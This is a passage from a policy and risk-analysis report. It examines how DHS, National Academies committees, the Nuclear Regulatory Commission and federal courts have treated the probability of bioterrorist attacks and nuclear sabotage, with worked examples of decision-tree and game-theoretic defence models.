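DHS found three allegations of mathematical error in the draft and accepted only this one. It rejected a claim that the probabilities at some branches might not add up to one, and another about how Battelle drew its samples. DHS traced the allegations to Alan Washburn, an outside reviewer who had attended none of the briefings and whose paper, *Review of BTRA Modeling* (National Research Council, 2008), appears as an appendix. Outsiders could not settle the matter because the BTRA report was classified, and DHS noted that the Academies' own peer reviewers had not seen it either. Judging by the published exchange, the committee's statement that mistakes had "corrupted results"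 looks too strong, but its argument about attackers does not depend on that statement.

### Disease models and missing data

The committee also criticised the disease models, which divide a population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered people and track movement between these groups. It found the models more detailed than the data on any listed pathogen could support, which can make rough guesses look more precise than they are.

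DHS replied that the committee had reviewed the wrong model. The 2006 assessment used this kind of model for only the six contagious agents, and a separate one for the other 22. The version the committee criticised came from a February 2007 briefing on plans for the 2008 assessment. DHS also found that passages in the draft closely followed an email from Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard professor who had heard most of that briefing and said he had been exposed to the work for an hour.

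This reply largely answers the criticism for 22 agents. For the other six, Lipsitch's email gave a good reason for caution. After 2001, several leading modellers studied the same disease, with excellent data from past epidemics, and disagreed about which response would work. They took several years to trace the disagreement to their different assumptions about when patients become infectious and how fast officials would act.

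### An attacker's decision tree

The committee did more than criticise. In the National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the seventh chapter, it described three ways to model attackers who choose. The first, the Bioterrorism Decision Model, keeps most of the BTRA's tree and makes four changes:

- Each terrorist decision becomes a choice of whichever branch leads to the greatest expected damage.
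- Experts give single probabilities for the remaining random events, with no distributions over them.
- The stages for the frequency of attack and for repeat attacks disappear.
- A simple random model of consequences replaces the elaborate ones.

An analyst solves such a tree backwards from the outcomes, averaging the damage at each chance event and, at each decision, keeping only the branch the attacker would prefer. US actions are chance events here because the attacker is uncertain about them. Standard commercial software can do this.

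In a hypothetical example, an attacker has three options, and a panel of experts has judged how likely the attacker is to choose each one.

| Attack | Chance of success | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths per attempt | Experts' probability of choice | Contribution in an event tree | Contribution in a decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |
| B | 60% | 150 | 90 | 0.4 | 36 | 0 |
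| C | 90% | 50 | 45 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 68.5 | 100 |

The event tree ranks the attacks B, C, A. In the decision tree, an attacker who wants the most expected deaths always chooses A, so the attack the event tree ranks last accounts for all the risk. The best defense changes too. Suppose the government can afford to halve one attack's chance of success. In the event tree, protecting against B prevents 18 expected deaths per attempt, and protecting against A prevents 5. In the decision tree, protecting against B prevents none, because the attacker was going to use A. Protecting against A prevents 10, because the attacker then switches to B and expects 90 deaths.

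The decision tree is also sensitive to small changes in uncertain estimates. If deaths from B were 170 instead of 150, a 13% increase, its expected toll would be 102, and the tree would assign all the probability to B instead of A. The same revision would barely change the event tree's results, which is reassuring if the experts are right about attackers and a defect if they are not.

Parnell developed the approach further with two colleagues at West Point. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) compared analyzing intelligent adversaries with analyzing uncertain hazards such as natural disasters and engineering failures. In their model, the defender makes decisions before the attack, the attacker makes decisions during it, and the defender acts after it. Chance affects whether the attack works, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does. Their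 bioterrorism example used notional data, so it shows how the method works but is not evidence about which threats are greatest.

### Defences that the attacker can see

Attackers can observe large public investments, so the committee's second model starts with the defender's spending. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, by Brown, Carlyle and Wood, adapts the model from military planning. The defender first chooses a set of defences within a budget. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack, or mixture of attacks, that does the most damage. The defender then limits the damage with whatever the initial investment made available, such as a stock of vaccine. The computer looks for the initial investment that minimizes the damage from the attacker's best response.

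Their small numerical example shows how the analysis can produce attack probabilities. Without defence, each of three attacks causes 10 units of damage. With a budget of 3, the best investment lowers the damage as shown in the second column below. That investment also pays for two kinds of response after the attack, and the defender can divide its effort between them.

| Attack | Damage after the investment | Reduction from response 1 | Reduction from response 2 |
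|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 7 | 1 | 0 |

If the defender were sure of the second attack, it would use response 2, and if it were sure of the third, it would use response 1. Either way, the damage would be limited to 6 units, so the attacker gains by keeping the defender unsure. The attacker's best plan is to choose the second and third attacks with probability 0.5 each, and the defender's best plan is to split its effort equally between the two responses. The second attack then causes 8 − 0.5 − 1 = 6.5 units of damage and the third causes 7 − 0.5 = 6.5. Neither side can improve on this. The attack probability of 0.5 follows from the damage figures and the budget, not from an expert's estimate.

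These probabilities describe the mixture of attacks that would hurt a well-prepared defender most. They are not a forecast, and a real group may have no interest in the third attack. The figure of 6.5 is also slightly pessimistic, because the model assumes the defender must respond without knowing which attack has occurred. If the defender knew, the damage would be 6.

Repeating the calculation for other budgets shows officials how expected damage changes with spending. In the example, expected damage falls from 10 with no budget to 9 with a budget of 2, 6.5 with 3 and 3.5 with 5. The BTRA did not show this. It ranked agents and left officials to work out which defences to buy.

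The BTRA's experts had explained their probabilities by talking about terrorists' resources and capabilities, and the assessment had then sorted these opinions into a few classes, such as "likely" (0.5) and "very likely" (0.8). Brown and colleagues proposed asking experts to estimate the resources instead, and using those estimates directly in a model that would derive the probabilities.

The method still needs a lot of data, because it requires an estimate of the expected damage for every pairing of defence and attack. Its inventors wrote that without such estimates "we have no business doing risk analysis". They also could not solve a model with all the alternating decisions in the BTRA's tree. To make the problem manageable, they let the attacker divide its effort into fractions and merged many steps into one, which tends to overstate what an attacker can do.

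Their model assumes that the attacker knows what the defender can do after an attack, but they also considered an attacker who does not. If keeping these response capabilities secret would not change the attacker's choice, they advised publicising them as a deterrent. If the capabilities are much better against some attacks than others, secrecy may draw the attacker towards the attacks the defender can handle.

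### A game with uncertain costs

A decision tree or an optimisation usually uses a single estimate of the damage from each attack, whereas the third model keeps the uncertainty in that estimate. *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, by Banks and Anderson, applied this model to an attack with a contagious disease. Its table has 12 costs, one for each combination of four defences (stockpile vaccine, add disease surveillance, also vaccinate key workers, or vaccinate nearly everyone) and three possibilities (no attack, a single small attack, or several coordinated ones).

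Experts gave a best estimate and a range for the costs, and Banks and Anderson turned these into probability distributions. A computer then drew 100 complete tables at random and found the best defence for each. Within each table, a cost had the same value in every cell where it appeared.

The winning defence depended on the rule used to choose it. Under the minimax rule, which picks the defence whose worst outcome is least bad, vaccinating nearly everyone won 41 times, vaccinating key workers 26, surveillance 24 and the stockpile 9. Banks and Anderson suspected that the lack of a clear winner might explain why public debate on the subject had been so divided.

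They then tried a second rule, which weights each possibility by its probability and picks the defence with the lowest expected cost. They initially assumed that, if the country only stockpiled vaccine, there was a 95% chance of no attack, a 4% chance of a single attack and a 1% chance of several. Under this rule, the stockpile had the lowest expected cost 96 times out of 100.

Both runs drew costs from the same distributions and differed only in how they treated the attacker. The minimax rule ignores the likelihood that nobody attacks. An official who adopts it is still making a judgment about attack probabilities, because the advice is the same as if an attack were almost certain. The second rule needs someone to estimate how likely each attack is, given each defence, which is what DHS had been criticised for using. Banks and Anderson admitted that these probabilities are hard to determine,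 and they tested more pessimistic and more optimistic figures.

Other assumptions also mattered. They called the assumption that one side's loss equals the other's gain "at best an approximation" for terrorism. They also valued a human life at $750,000 in one part of the paper and $2.86 million in another, a difference that could easily affect how mass vaccination compares with a stockpile. The exercise was meant to explain a method, not to settle vaccine policy.

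### What attackers know

DHS's main objection was that the first two models assume terrorists know which option will do the most harm. DHS thought this unrealistic for biological attacks, where it is often far from obvious how an early choice affects the final toll. The US government had spent a decade on such modelling and still could not always predict the consequences. A realistic model would therefore need to use the consequences that terrorists *believe* would follow from each option. DHS had no data on those beliefs, and already had trouble tracking what terrorists did. It added that terrorist groups have complicated aims that are hard to reduce to a single quantity.

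The committee defended the assumption as cautious. It cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that the group wanted to maximise the damage the United States wants to minimise. If an attacker has some other aim or makes a mistake, the defender does better than the model predicts. The committee wrote that the recommendation required evaluating the risk from attacks designed to defeat US defences, not predicting what terrorists would do.

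This holds for the total harm per attempt, but not for how to spend the money, because preparing for the cleverest possible attacker can prevent fewer deaths if the actual attackers are less clever. In the table of three attacks, an attacker who misjudges the options cannot cause more than 100 expected deaths, provided the estimates of success and harm are right. But suppose attackers choose as the experts thought, using B and C nine times out of ten. A government that trusted the decision tree and protected against A would prevent 5 expected deaths per attempt, when it could have prevented 18 by protecting against B.

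One fix is to assign probabilities to what the attacker believes. If analysts think there is a 60% chance that the attacker rates A highest and a 40% chance that it rates B highest, the probabilities of choosing A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, and the expected toll is 96. This meets part of DHS's objection because it allows for the attacker being wrong, but the 60% still has to come from expert judgment.

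With this method, experts judge the attacker's goals, which are more stable than attack probabilities. When an official proposes a new defence, the analyst can change the chances of success and solve the model again to see where the attacker would strike, without reconvening the experts for every combination of defences. If the assumed goals are wrong, all the answers will be wrong in the same direction, but a critic can see the assumption and try another.

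DHS was less opposed to this than the tone of its reply suggests. It accepted most of the committee's conclusions as workable, said it had already carried out several in the 2008 assessment, and planned to study decision models from fiscal year 2009. The committee also softened its claims slightly. According to DHS, the committee claimed in the January draft that the decision model resolved all the major deficiencies of the BTRA. In the published chapter, it says only that the model has the potential to do so, and concedes that each of the three models may be inadequate alone. After DHS updated the BTRA in 2008, Parnell and colleagues nevertheless held that none of the changes would alter the committee's assessment of the method.

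## The case that sabotage likelihood cannot be quantified: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the courts

DHS and the Academies committee disagreed about where an attack probability should come from, but both thought analysts could estimate one. The NRC has maintained for decades that nobody can estimate the probability of an attack, at least on a particular nuclear plant. Its view carries weight because the agency relies on PRA for accidents. Opponents of nuclear projects have challenged this view in court several times, so the NRC has had to explain its reasoning in some detail.

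### From Turkey Point to the safety goals

In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, refused to consider the risk of enemy attack or sabotage in a licensing hearing for the Turkey Point reactors in Florida. It wrote that the subject was extremely speculative and that examining it would involve information that was sensitive for national defence. It would take up such questions only if Congress clearly told it to. A federal appeals court upheld the ruling the next year. This account comes from *In the Matter of Private Fuel Storage L.L.C* (2002), the decision in which the NRC set out its position most fully.

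The argument began with two parts, one about knowledge and one about secrecy. The secrecy part would hold even if analysts could estimate the probability of sabotage perfectly.

The question came back when the NRC tried to say how safe a reactor should be. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its standing panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, urged it to adopt numerical goals. The agency issued goals for a trial period in 1983 and a final version in 1986, which put two limits on the risk to the public:

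- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. "Near" meant within 50 miles in 1983 and within 10 miles in 1986.

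NRC staff put the ordinary risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year and that of fatal cancer at about 2 in 1,000. The limits are therefore roughly 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million per person per year. The 1983 version added a guideline that a large-scale core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation.

None of these numbers covers sabotage. The NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material in 1983 because there was "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk", and it kept the exclusion in 1986. In the same passage it promised to do whatever was needed to keep such risks "at their present, very low, level".

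The two statements are hard to reconcile, because an agency with no measure of a risk cannot know that the risk is very low. A charitable reading is that the NRC had a rough degree of belief that the risk was low, based on guards, fences and the absence of any successful attack, but had no frequency it could defend. Under Kaplan and Garrick's definition, that degree of belief is itself a probability.

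Even in 1983, the agency was not consistent about whether the likelihood of sabotage could be quantified. Its proposed policy on severe accidents that year listed earthquakes, sabotage and multiple human errors as causes with limited data. It suggested that applicants rely on the best qualified experts, who could give either subjective numerical probabilities or qualitative assessments. DHS took a similar approach to bioterrorism in 2006.

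According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the advisory committee suggested in 1980 that the agency limit the frequency of core melts and separately limit the chance that a melt leads to a large release. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 years, given complications such as sabotage and earthquakes. The second limit applies only once a melt has happened, so it requires no estimate of how often anyone attacks. It is only a partial solution, because a saboteur might be able to defeat the containment as well as the cooling, and then the chance of a release after a melt would be higher for sabotage than for accidents.

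In a 1996 general environmental study for plants seeking 20 more years of operation, the NRC wrote that the threat of sabotage "cannot be accurately quantified" but that acts of sabotage "are not reasonably expected". If one did occur, the NRC expected the damage and radioactive release to be "no worse than those expected from internally initiated events", meaning accidents that begin inside the plant. It therefore concluded that the risk from sabotage is small.

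The comparison with accidents covers only consequences. If sabotage and accidents lead to the same release, and accidents cause one every 100,000 years, the risk from sabotage is small only if successful attacks are also very rare. The conclusion depends on the phrase "not reasonably expected", which is an unquantified judgment about likelihood.

### The Private Fuel Storage decision

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC had to defend its position at length. Private Fuel Storage, a company formed by electric utilities, wanted a licence to store highly radioactive spent fuel from reactors on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in Utah. The state thought the facility might one day hold the country's entire stock of spent fuel, and asked the NRC to study what would happen if terrorists flew a large airliner into the site.

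Utah relied on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1969 law that requires federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of a major decision before making it, but leaves the decision to them. Courts have read NEPA to cover reasonably foreseeable effects but not remote and speculative ones. Utah argued that the attacks on other targets made an attack foreseeable in this case, so the agency should assume one and study the consequences. It did not ask for an estimate of how likely an attack was.

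The NRC refused in December 2002, and applied the same reasoning to three other nuclear projects on the same day. It gave four grounds, each of which it considered sufficient alone:

- Causation. An attack by a third party is too far removed from the natural or expected consequences of granting a licence.
- Likelihood. Nobody can determine the risk of an attack, so an analysis would be close to meaningless.
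- Worst cases. Assuming an attack and calculating its effects is a "worst case" analysis, which the Supreme Court had ruled in 1989 that NEPA does not require.
- Secrecy. NEPA reviews are public, and a useful review of an attack would have to discuss how a facility is vulnerable and how its owners protect it.

The NRC wrote that the chance of an attack on a particular facility "cannot be ascertained with confidence by any state-of-the-art methodology" and that even a qualitative assessment would be highly speculative. It said it could predict storms and earthquakes at a site reasonably well but knew of no similar principles for predicting terrorism.

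There is a good case for this position. Terrorists had never flown an airliner into a nuclear facility, so there was no past frequency to use. An expert's degree of belief about one site in the Utah desert would have rested on very little evidence, and it would have had to hold up in a licensing hearing, where opponents can cross-examine the agency's witnesses and a board must make a finding. DHS used its bioterrorism estimates to help set priorities, for which a rough ranking can be useful. A number used to decide whether one company gets a licence has to meet a higher standard, especially when the intelligence behind it is secret.

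The NRC then weakened its case by offering an estimate anyway. If it were to speculate, it wrote, "our guess is that the probability is actually minuscule". It reasoned that airports and airlines had better security, intelligence agencies were more alert, and terrorists would find many other targets "far more inviting" than a remote site with strong storage casks. These reasons are sensible, and experts give similar ones in an elicitation. By calling the probability minuscule and explaining why, the NRC made the kind of qualitative assessment it had just called highly speculative.

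The remark about other targets conflicts with the NRC's claim elsewhere in the decision that the terrorist threat is "entirely independent of the facility". The NRC used that claim to argue that licensing the site would not cause an attack. But if terrorists prefer some targets because of where they are and how strongly they are built, the threat to a site depends on the site. The committee that reviewed the DHS assessment would have agreed with the remark about targets but not with the claim of independence.

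The agency also worried that if NEPA covered terrorism at this site, it would cover it everywhere, and thousands of reviews of highways, dams and bridges would have to include attacks. The NRC denied that it was ignoring the danger. In February 2002 it had required added security measures at all 104 operating power reactors under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes the agency responsible for public safety whatever an environmental review finds. That law, not NEPA, is the basis for the design basis threat, the attacker that a licensee must be able to defeat.

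### Who must supply the method

The NRC's main precedent came from a case about the Limerick plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia. Limerick's owner had carried out a PRA that covered fires and earthquakes, and had changed the design as a result. The analysis left out sabotage, which NRC staff considered "beyond the state of the art". The staff nevertheless judged that any additional risk from sabotage lay within the uncertainties of the accident estimates. That judgment implies a limit on the size of the sabotage risk, and the staff cited nothing to support one. If an accident estimate could be too low by a factor of ten, for example, sabotage would have to add less than about nine times the estimated accident risk.

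A citizens' group, Limerick Ecology Action, sued. Judge Becker (1989), writing for the majority of a Third Circuit panel in *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, upheld the agency's position on sabotage. He reasoned that the court owed the NRC its greatest deference on a scientific question of this kind. He also wrote that the group had to offer "some method or theory" by which the agency could have meaningfully analysed the risk, and had not done so.

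Becker compared the case with an earlier dispute about Three Mile Island, in which residents wanted the NRC to consider psychological stress. The NRC had said that it could not quantify stress, but the residents produced convincing evidence that stress could be quantified, and agency staff admitted that other organisations were doing so to some extent. An NRC licensing board then ruled that the agency had to consider it. In the Limerick case the court found no comparable evidence or admission. It added in a footnote that an agency cannot refuse to consider a risk merely by asserting that the risk is unquantifiable.

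The group did have some evidence. Steven Sholly of the Union of Concerned Scientists stated that insiders had committed at least eleven acts of sabotage at nuclear plants between 1971 and 1981. These acts could provide a starting frequency, as records of pipe breaks do for accidents. But an analyst would also need to know the chance that such an act leads to severe damage, and the count is of little use for estimating attacks by outsiders. The NRC's boards found the evidence insufficient, and the court did not overrule them.

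The NRC's appeal board had defended the exclusion by calling sabotage "stochastic human behavior" that no known principle could predict. "Stochastic" is an odd word here, because it means random and sabotage is planned.

Judge Anthony Scirica dissented from Becker's ruling on this point. In his view, the NRC had treated "meaningful" as if it meant "quantifiable", and no statute, regulation or earlier case allowed an agency to ignore a risk because it could not put a number on it. NEPA requires agencies to develop ways of considering values that nobody has yet quantified. Courts had let agencies leave out "remote and highly speculative" consequences, but a risk had to be both, and the NRC had never found that sabotage was remote.

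Scirica also thought the court had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The NRC claimed that no method existed, so it should have had to show this, but it had cited no studies. There was some evidence that specialists were still debating the question. In a hearing about the Indian Point plant near New York, a witness said that the European Communities had begun to include sabotage in their PRA models, and NRC staff acknowledged that members of the agency's own advisory committee had been urging them for three or four years to try a PRA of sabotage.

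The NRC's position became harder to defend under Becker's test after another federal agency produced attack probabilities for bioterrorism in 2006. A challenger could have cited them as evidence that responsible organisations were quantifying the likelihood of terrorist attacks. The NRC could reasonably have answered that dividing a national risk among 28 biological agents is much easier than estimating the annual chance of an attack on one site, and that the Academies had advised against using even the bioterrorism estimates.

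### A review without a number

The Ninth Circuit came to the opposite conclusion in a case about the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where the owner wanted to build a storage facility for spent fuel. The NRC had refused to consider terrorism there, citing its Utah decision. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2006) found that the NRC's four grounds, alone or together, did not justify a categorical refusal.

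Thomas wrote that the NRC's objection "misses the point", because an agency can study the likely types of attack, the facility's vulnerabilities and the effects of different releases without knowing the numerical probability of an attack. The NRC already did this in its security work, and its 1983 proposal had allowed for qualitative assessments. In effect, the court was asking for the conditional risk, meaning the risk given that an attack occurs.

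The court also found that, even if a number were necessary, the NRC had not shown that the risk was unquantifiable. Its reasoning here is much weaker. It thought the agency could not claim that a meaningful assessment was impossible while conducting a "top to bottom" review of security. But an agency can review guards, barriers and the effects of a crash without estimating how often attacks happen, and the NRC had claimed only that it lacked that estimate. The court also pointed to the national terrorism alert system and a commercial index of terrorism risk by country, but neither gives the probability of an attack on a particular plant. The ruling shows more convincingly that the NRC failed to prove its claim than that the claim was false.

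The court dealt with the other grounds more quickly. The opponents had asked for an analysis of the range of likely effects of an attack, not of the worst case. Secrecy might justify changing the review procedure but not skipping the review, because the Supreme Court had held in 1981 that the Navy could keep an environmental review from the public but still had to carry one out. On causation, the test was whether an attack was so remote and speculative that the agency could ignore it, and Thomas found it hard to reconcile that view with the money and effort the government was spending to prevent one.

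The court sent the case back and let the NRC choose how to carry out the review. The agency's supplementary assessment, finished in August 2007, is the best evidence of how it considers an attack when it has to. Its staff started from a general set of "plausible" scenarios, selected with information from law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and compared the design and location of the Diablo Canyon store with the assumptions in their general studies. For the most severe plausible scenarios, they projected a dose to the nearest resident below 5 rem, the annual limit for American radiation workers. They concluded that the store would have no significant effect on the environment.

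The staff called the probability of an attack "very low". They said they could not readily quantify it, but that it could be "qualitatively assessed to be acceptable". Less than five years earlier, the NRC had written that even a qualitative assessment would be highly speculative.

The assessment also depends on likelihood in a less obvious way. The staff study only scenarios that count as "plausible." They analyze each of these fully, as if it were going to happen, and drop the rest, as if their probability were zero. Someone must therefore judge how likely each scenario is and compare that judgment with a cut-off, even though nobody writes down either figure.

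The opponents, a local group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, went back to court and argued that the NRC had screened out credible attacks. One complaint was that the agency had used an indicator called "Ease" as a stand-in for probability. Ease scores how difficult a sabotage scenario would be to complete, based on the time, complexity and technology it requires. Difficulty probably does influence what attackers choose, but it is more a measure of vulnerability than of threat, and an attack can be easy yet unlikely because nobody wants to make it. The court did not decide the merits of this complaint because the group had raised it late and did not contest the NRC's finding that it lacked a good excuse.

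In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011), Judge Thomas again wrote for the panel, and this time the NRC won. The agency had made factual findings about plausible attacks and their consequences. The court held that the agency did not have to give the group access to the secret material, even in a closed hearing and if the group's lawyer and expert had security clearances. The court accepted the staff's assurance that they had considered the group's own scenario and that it did not change their conclusion.

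Together, the two rulings give the public less than the 2006 decision seemed to promise. The NRC must consider an attack, but it chooses the scenarios, judges their likelihood in words rather than numbers, and keeps most of its reasoning secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether "acceptable" means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### The split between the courts

In March 2009, between the two Diablo Canyon rulings, the Third Circuit again sided with the NRC. New Jersey had wanted the agency to study an aircraft attack on the Oyster Creek plant before renewing the plant's licence. *Recent Court of Appeals Decision in New Jersey Dep't. of Environmental Protection* (Bauser, 2009), a letter from the nuclear industry's trade association, brought the ruling to the attention of the judges handling the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

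Judge Jane Roth's opinion is mostly about causation. She relied on two Supreme Court decisions that require a "reasonably close causal relationship" between an agency's action and an environmental effect, and wrote that this relationship seems to extend only as far as the agency's control. The NRC does not control the airspace above the plants it licenses, and an aircraft attack would require a crime by a third party and a failure by all the agencies responsible for preventing it. She disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, but noted that its case involved a new facility, which might be more closely connected to an attack than the renewal of an old plant's licence.

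This reasoning fits aircraft attacks better than other kinds. The NRC regulates the guards and barriers that protect a plant from attackers on the ground, so it has considerable control over whether those attackers succeed. It also controls how strong a licensee's storage casks are, which affects how much harm an aircraft attack would do.

Roth gave a separate reason for rejecting New Jersey's request. The NRC had already considered sabotage in its 1996 study and found that the effects would be no worse than those of a severe accident. The state had not shown that a more meaningful analysis was possible, and the Limerick decision put that burden on the challenger. The Third Circuit therefore decided only that the state had not proved that a competent analyst could estimate the probability of an attack, and left open whether one could. The Ninth Circuit, by contrast, decided that the NRC had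 not shown such an estimate to be impossible.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the first Diablo Canyon case in 2007 and has not ruled on terrorism under NEPA, but its 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* favours the NRC. The case concerned a planned railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the federal rail regulator for not studying the effects of the additional drilling and refining. The justices reversed without dissent. They held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate, and that courts must defer substantially to an agency's reasonable choices about the scope of its review.

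The ruling on deference is the larger threat to the 2006 decision, because the Ninth Circuit reviewed the NRC's refusal for reasonableness and gave the agency little benefit of the doubt. The ruling on separate projects is less clearly relevant. A terrorist is a third party, like an oil driller, but the radioactive release would come from the facility the NRC licensed. In a 1983 case about Three Mile Island, the Supreme Court wrote that the effects of an accident, if one happens, are an "entirely different case" from the fear of one.

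The rules have changed in the same direction. Congress amended NEPA in 2023 to refer expressly to reasonably foreseeable effects and to limit the length of reviews. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, including a provision the Ninth Circuit had relied on that told agencies to consider catastrophic effects even when their probability is low. A presidential order in May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its own environmental rules. The 2006 decision remains precedent in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers, but a challenger who relied on it now would have a harder case.

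These changes all concern how much an agency has to study and how closely a court may check its work. None of them is a reason to think attack probabilities are easier or harder to estimate than they were in 2002.

### Spent fuel and the value of an omitted risk

Two National Academies committees have also examined whether the likelihood of sabotage can be quantified. Congress asked for the first study after the 2001 attacks, and the committee delivered a classified report in 2004 and a public version, *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage*, in 2006. The committee found that the probability of terrorist attacks on spent fuel storage "cannot be assessed quantitatively or comparatively", because nobody can predict the behaviour and motives of terrorists.

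The spent-fuel committee's position supports the NRC's and in one respect goes further, because the committee also rejected judgments about which of two attacks is more likely. Ezell and von Winterfeldt thought that experts could at least make such judgments, and the NRC made one when it said that terrorists would prefer other targets to the Utah site.

But the committee drew a different conclusion from the NRC's. It reasoned that because nobody could predict what terrorists would do, spent fuel could not be dismissed as a target, particularly given the public's dread of radiation. It wanted the NRC to study vulnerabilities and consequences further, plant by plant. The NRC had used the same uncertainty to argue that its environmental reviews should leave attacks out. Not knowing the likelihood of an attack does not by itself favour either policy, and the choice between them depends on how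 officials treat a risk they cannot quantify.

Leaving a risk out of a cost–benefit calculation has the same effect as setting its probability to zero. The NRC's 1983 safety goals valued a reduction in risk at $1,000 per person-rem averted. A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, equal to one person receiving one rem or ten people receiving a tenth of a rem each. The staff use cost–benefit calculations when they consider a backfit, a change the agency requires at an existing plant. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (2001), Travers, the agency's senior staff official, told the commissioners that the goals were not a regulation but had influenced the guidelines for analysing backfits.

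Suppose a backfit costs $3 million, works for 20 years, and would prevent a release that exposes the public to a total of 5 million person-rem, whether an accident or sabotage caused it. Accidents would cause such a release once in 100,000 years. Ignoring discounting and property damage, the value of the backfit depends on the assumed likelihood of sabotage as follows.

| Frequency of the release from sabotage | Expected dose averted in 20 years (person-rem) | Value at $1,000 each | Result |
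|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1,000 | $1 million | Reject |
| 1 in 100,000 per year | 2,000 | $2 million | Reject |
| 1 in 50,000 per year | 3,000 | $3 million | Break even |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 11,000 | $11 million | Accept |

An analyst who leaves sabotage out of the calculation and rejects the backfit makes the same decision as one who believes that successful sabotage happens less than once in 50,000 years, even if the first analyst thinks the frequency cannot be quantified. Leaving sabotage out has the same effect as setting its frequency to zero, which nobody in the dispute defends.

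According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history, under the 1983 version of the goals, staff were to do no further cost–benefit analysis once a plant met all the design objectives. Those objectives covered only accidents, so once a plant met them, nobody would ask whether an inexpensive change might also reduce the harm from an attack.

Leaving sabotage out of risk calculations matters less if another part of the agency deals with it well. The NRC sets its security requirements separately and does not base them on such calculations. But when a measure helps against both accidents and attacks, the safety analysts count only part of its benefit, and the security staff may not regard it as a security measure at all.

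Spent fuel storage is such a case. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, NRC staff studied whether plants should move spent fuel from cooling pools to dry casks sooner than planned. They concluded in 2013 that the safety gain was too small to justify the cost, and the commissioners dropped the idea the next year. The second Academies committee reviewed this work in *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety and Security of U.S. Nuclear Plants* (2016). It criticised the analysis for leaving out sabotage and recommended a new risk assessment covering both accidents and sabotage, for pools and casks. It did not claim that including sabotage would reverse the result.

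The 2016 committee also disagreed with its predecessor about what analysts can do. It thought that event trees could help them explore attack scenarios systematically, and that expert elicitation could rank the scenarios and estimate their likelihood. It warned that the list of scenarios might be incomplete and that the estimates would be subjective and very uncertain, but still expected the results to be useful for security. DHS had used these methods in 2006. The 2016 committee recommended them with adaptive attackers in mind, and wanted the experts to consider how an adversary would respond to new defences.

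## Deciding about security without an attack probability

The NRC has set security rules for reactors since 1977 while maintaining that nobody can quantify the likelihood of sabotage. It does this mainly by describing an attacker in advance and requiring every plant to be able to defeat that attacker. Analysts have proposed other methods, such as limiting the harm an attack could do, scoring how hard an attack would be, or calculating how often attacks would have to occur for a defence to be worth its cost. Each method leaves the attack probability out of the calculation, but someone usually still has to judge how likely attacks are, often in private.

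### The design basis threat

The owner of a nuclear plant trains guards to hold off an attacker of a chosen size, called the design basis threat, much as engineers build a levee to hold back a flood of a chosen size. Hydrologists can say roughly how often a river will exceed the chosen flood, but the NRC gives no estimate of how often attackers will exceed the design basis threat. Its regulations describe the attacker in general terms and leave details such as weapons to classified documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014).

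The public description of the threat that plants must defend against has grown over time. The 1977 version covered lightly armed individuals and groups who might have inside information. In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs, after an intrusion at a plant and the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. After September 2001 it issued secret orders requiring plants to defend against a stronger threat, and a 2007 rule added attackers who work in several teams, are willing to die, or strike through computer networks. An analyst using Bayes' theorem would also have raised the probability of a vehicle bomb after 1993. The NRC responded without estimating a probability, by requiring plants to defend against vehicle bombs.

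The Ninth Circuit's *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) is a detailed public account of how the agency draws that line. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued along with New York State and the Diablo Canyon group because the 2007 rule left out attacks from the air. To keep its flexibility, the NRC had deliberately avoided stating a standard for what the threat should include. Judge Cynthia Hall, writing for the majority, inferred two tests from the agency's past decisions. The threat had to be credible, and it had to be one that private guards could reasonably be expected to fight off.

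Calling an attack scenario credible means judging that its likelihood is above some cut-off, without stating the cut-off. NRC staff did this when they chose "plausible" scenarios for Diablo Canyon. Anyone who wrote a reference attacker into an AI licence would also have to choose a cut-off.

The test of what guards can reasonably do mostly concerns who should defend the plant. Nobody in the case disputed that an attack by airliner was credible. Hall accepted the NRC's argument that an airliner used in an attack is more like a missile than a vehicle, because guards cannot have the weapons to prevent the impact and have nobody to fight after it. The rule that came out of the Turkey Point dispute in 1967 excuses plants from defending themselves against enemies of the United States for a similar reason.

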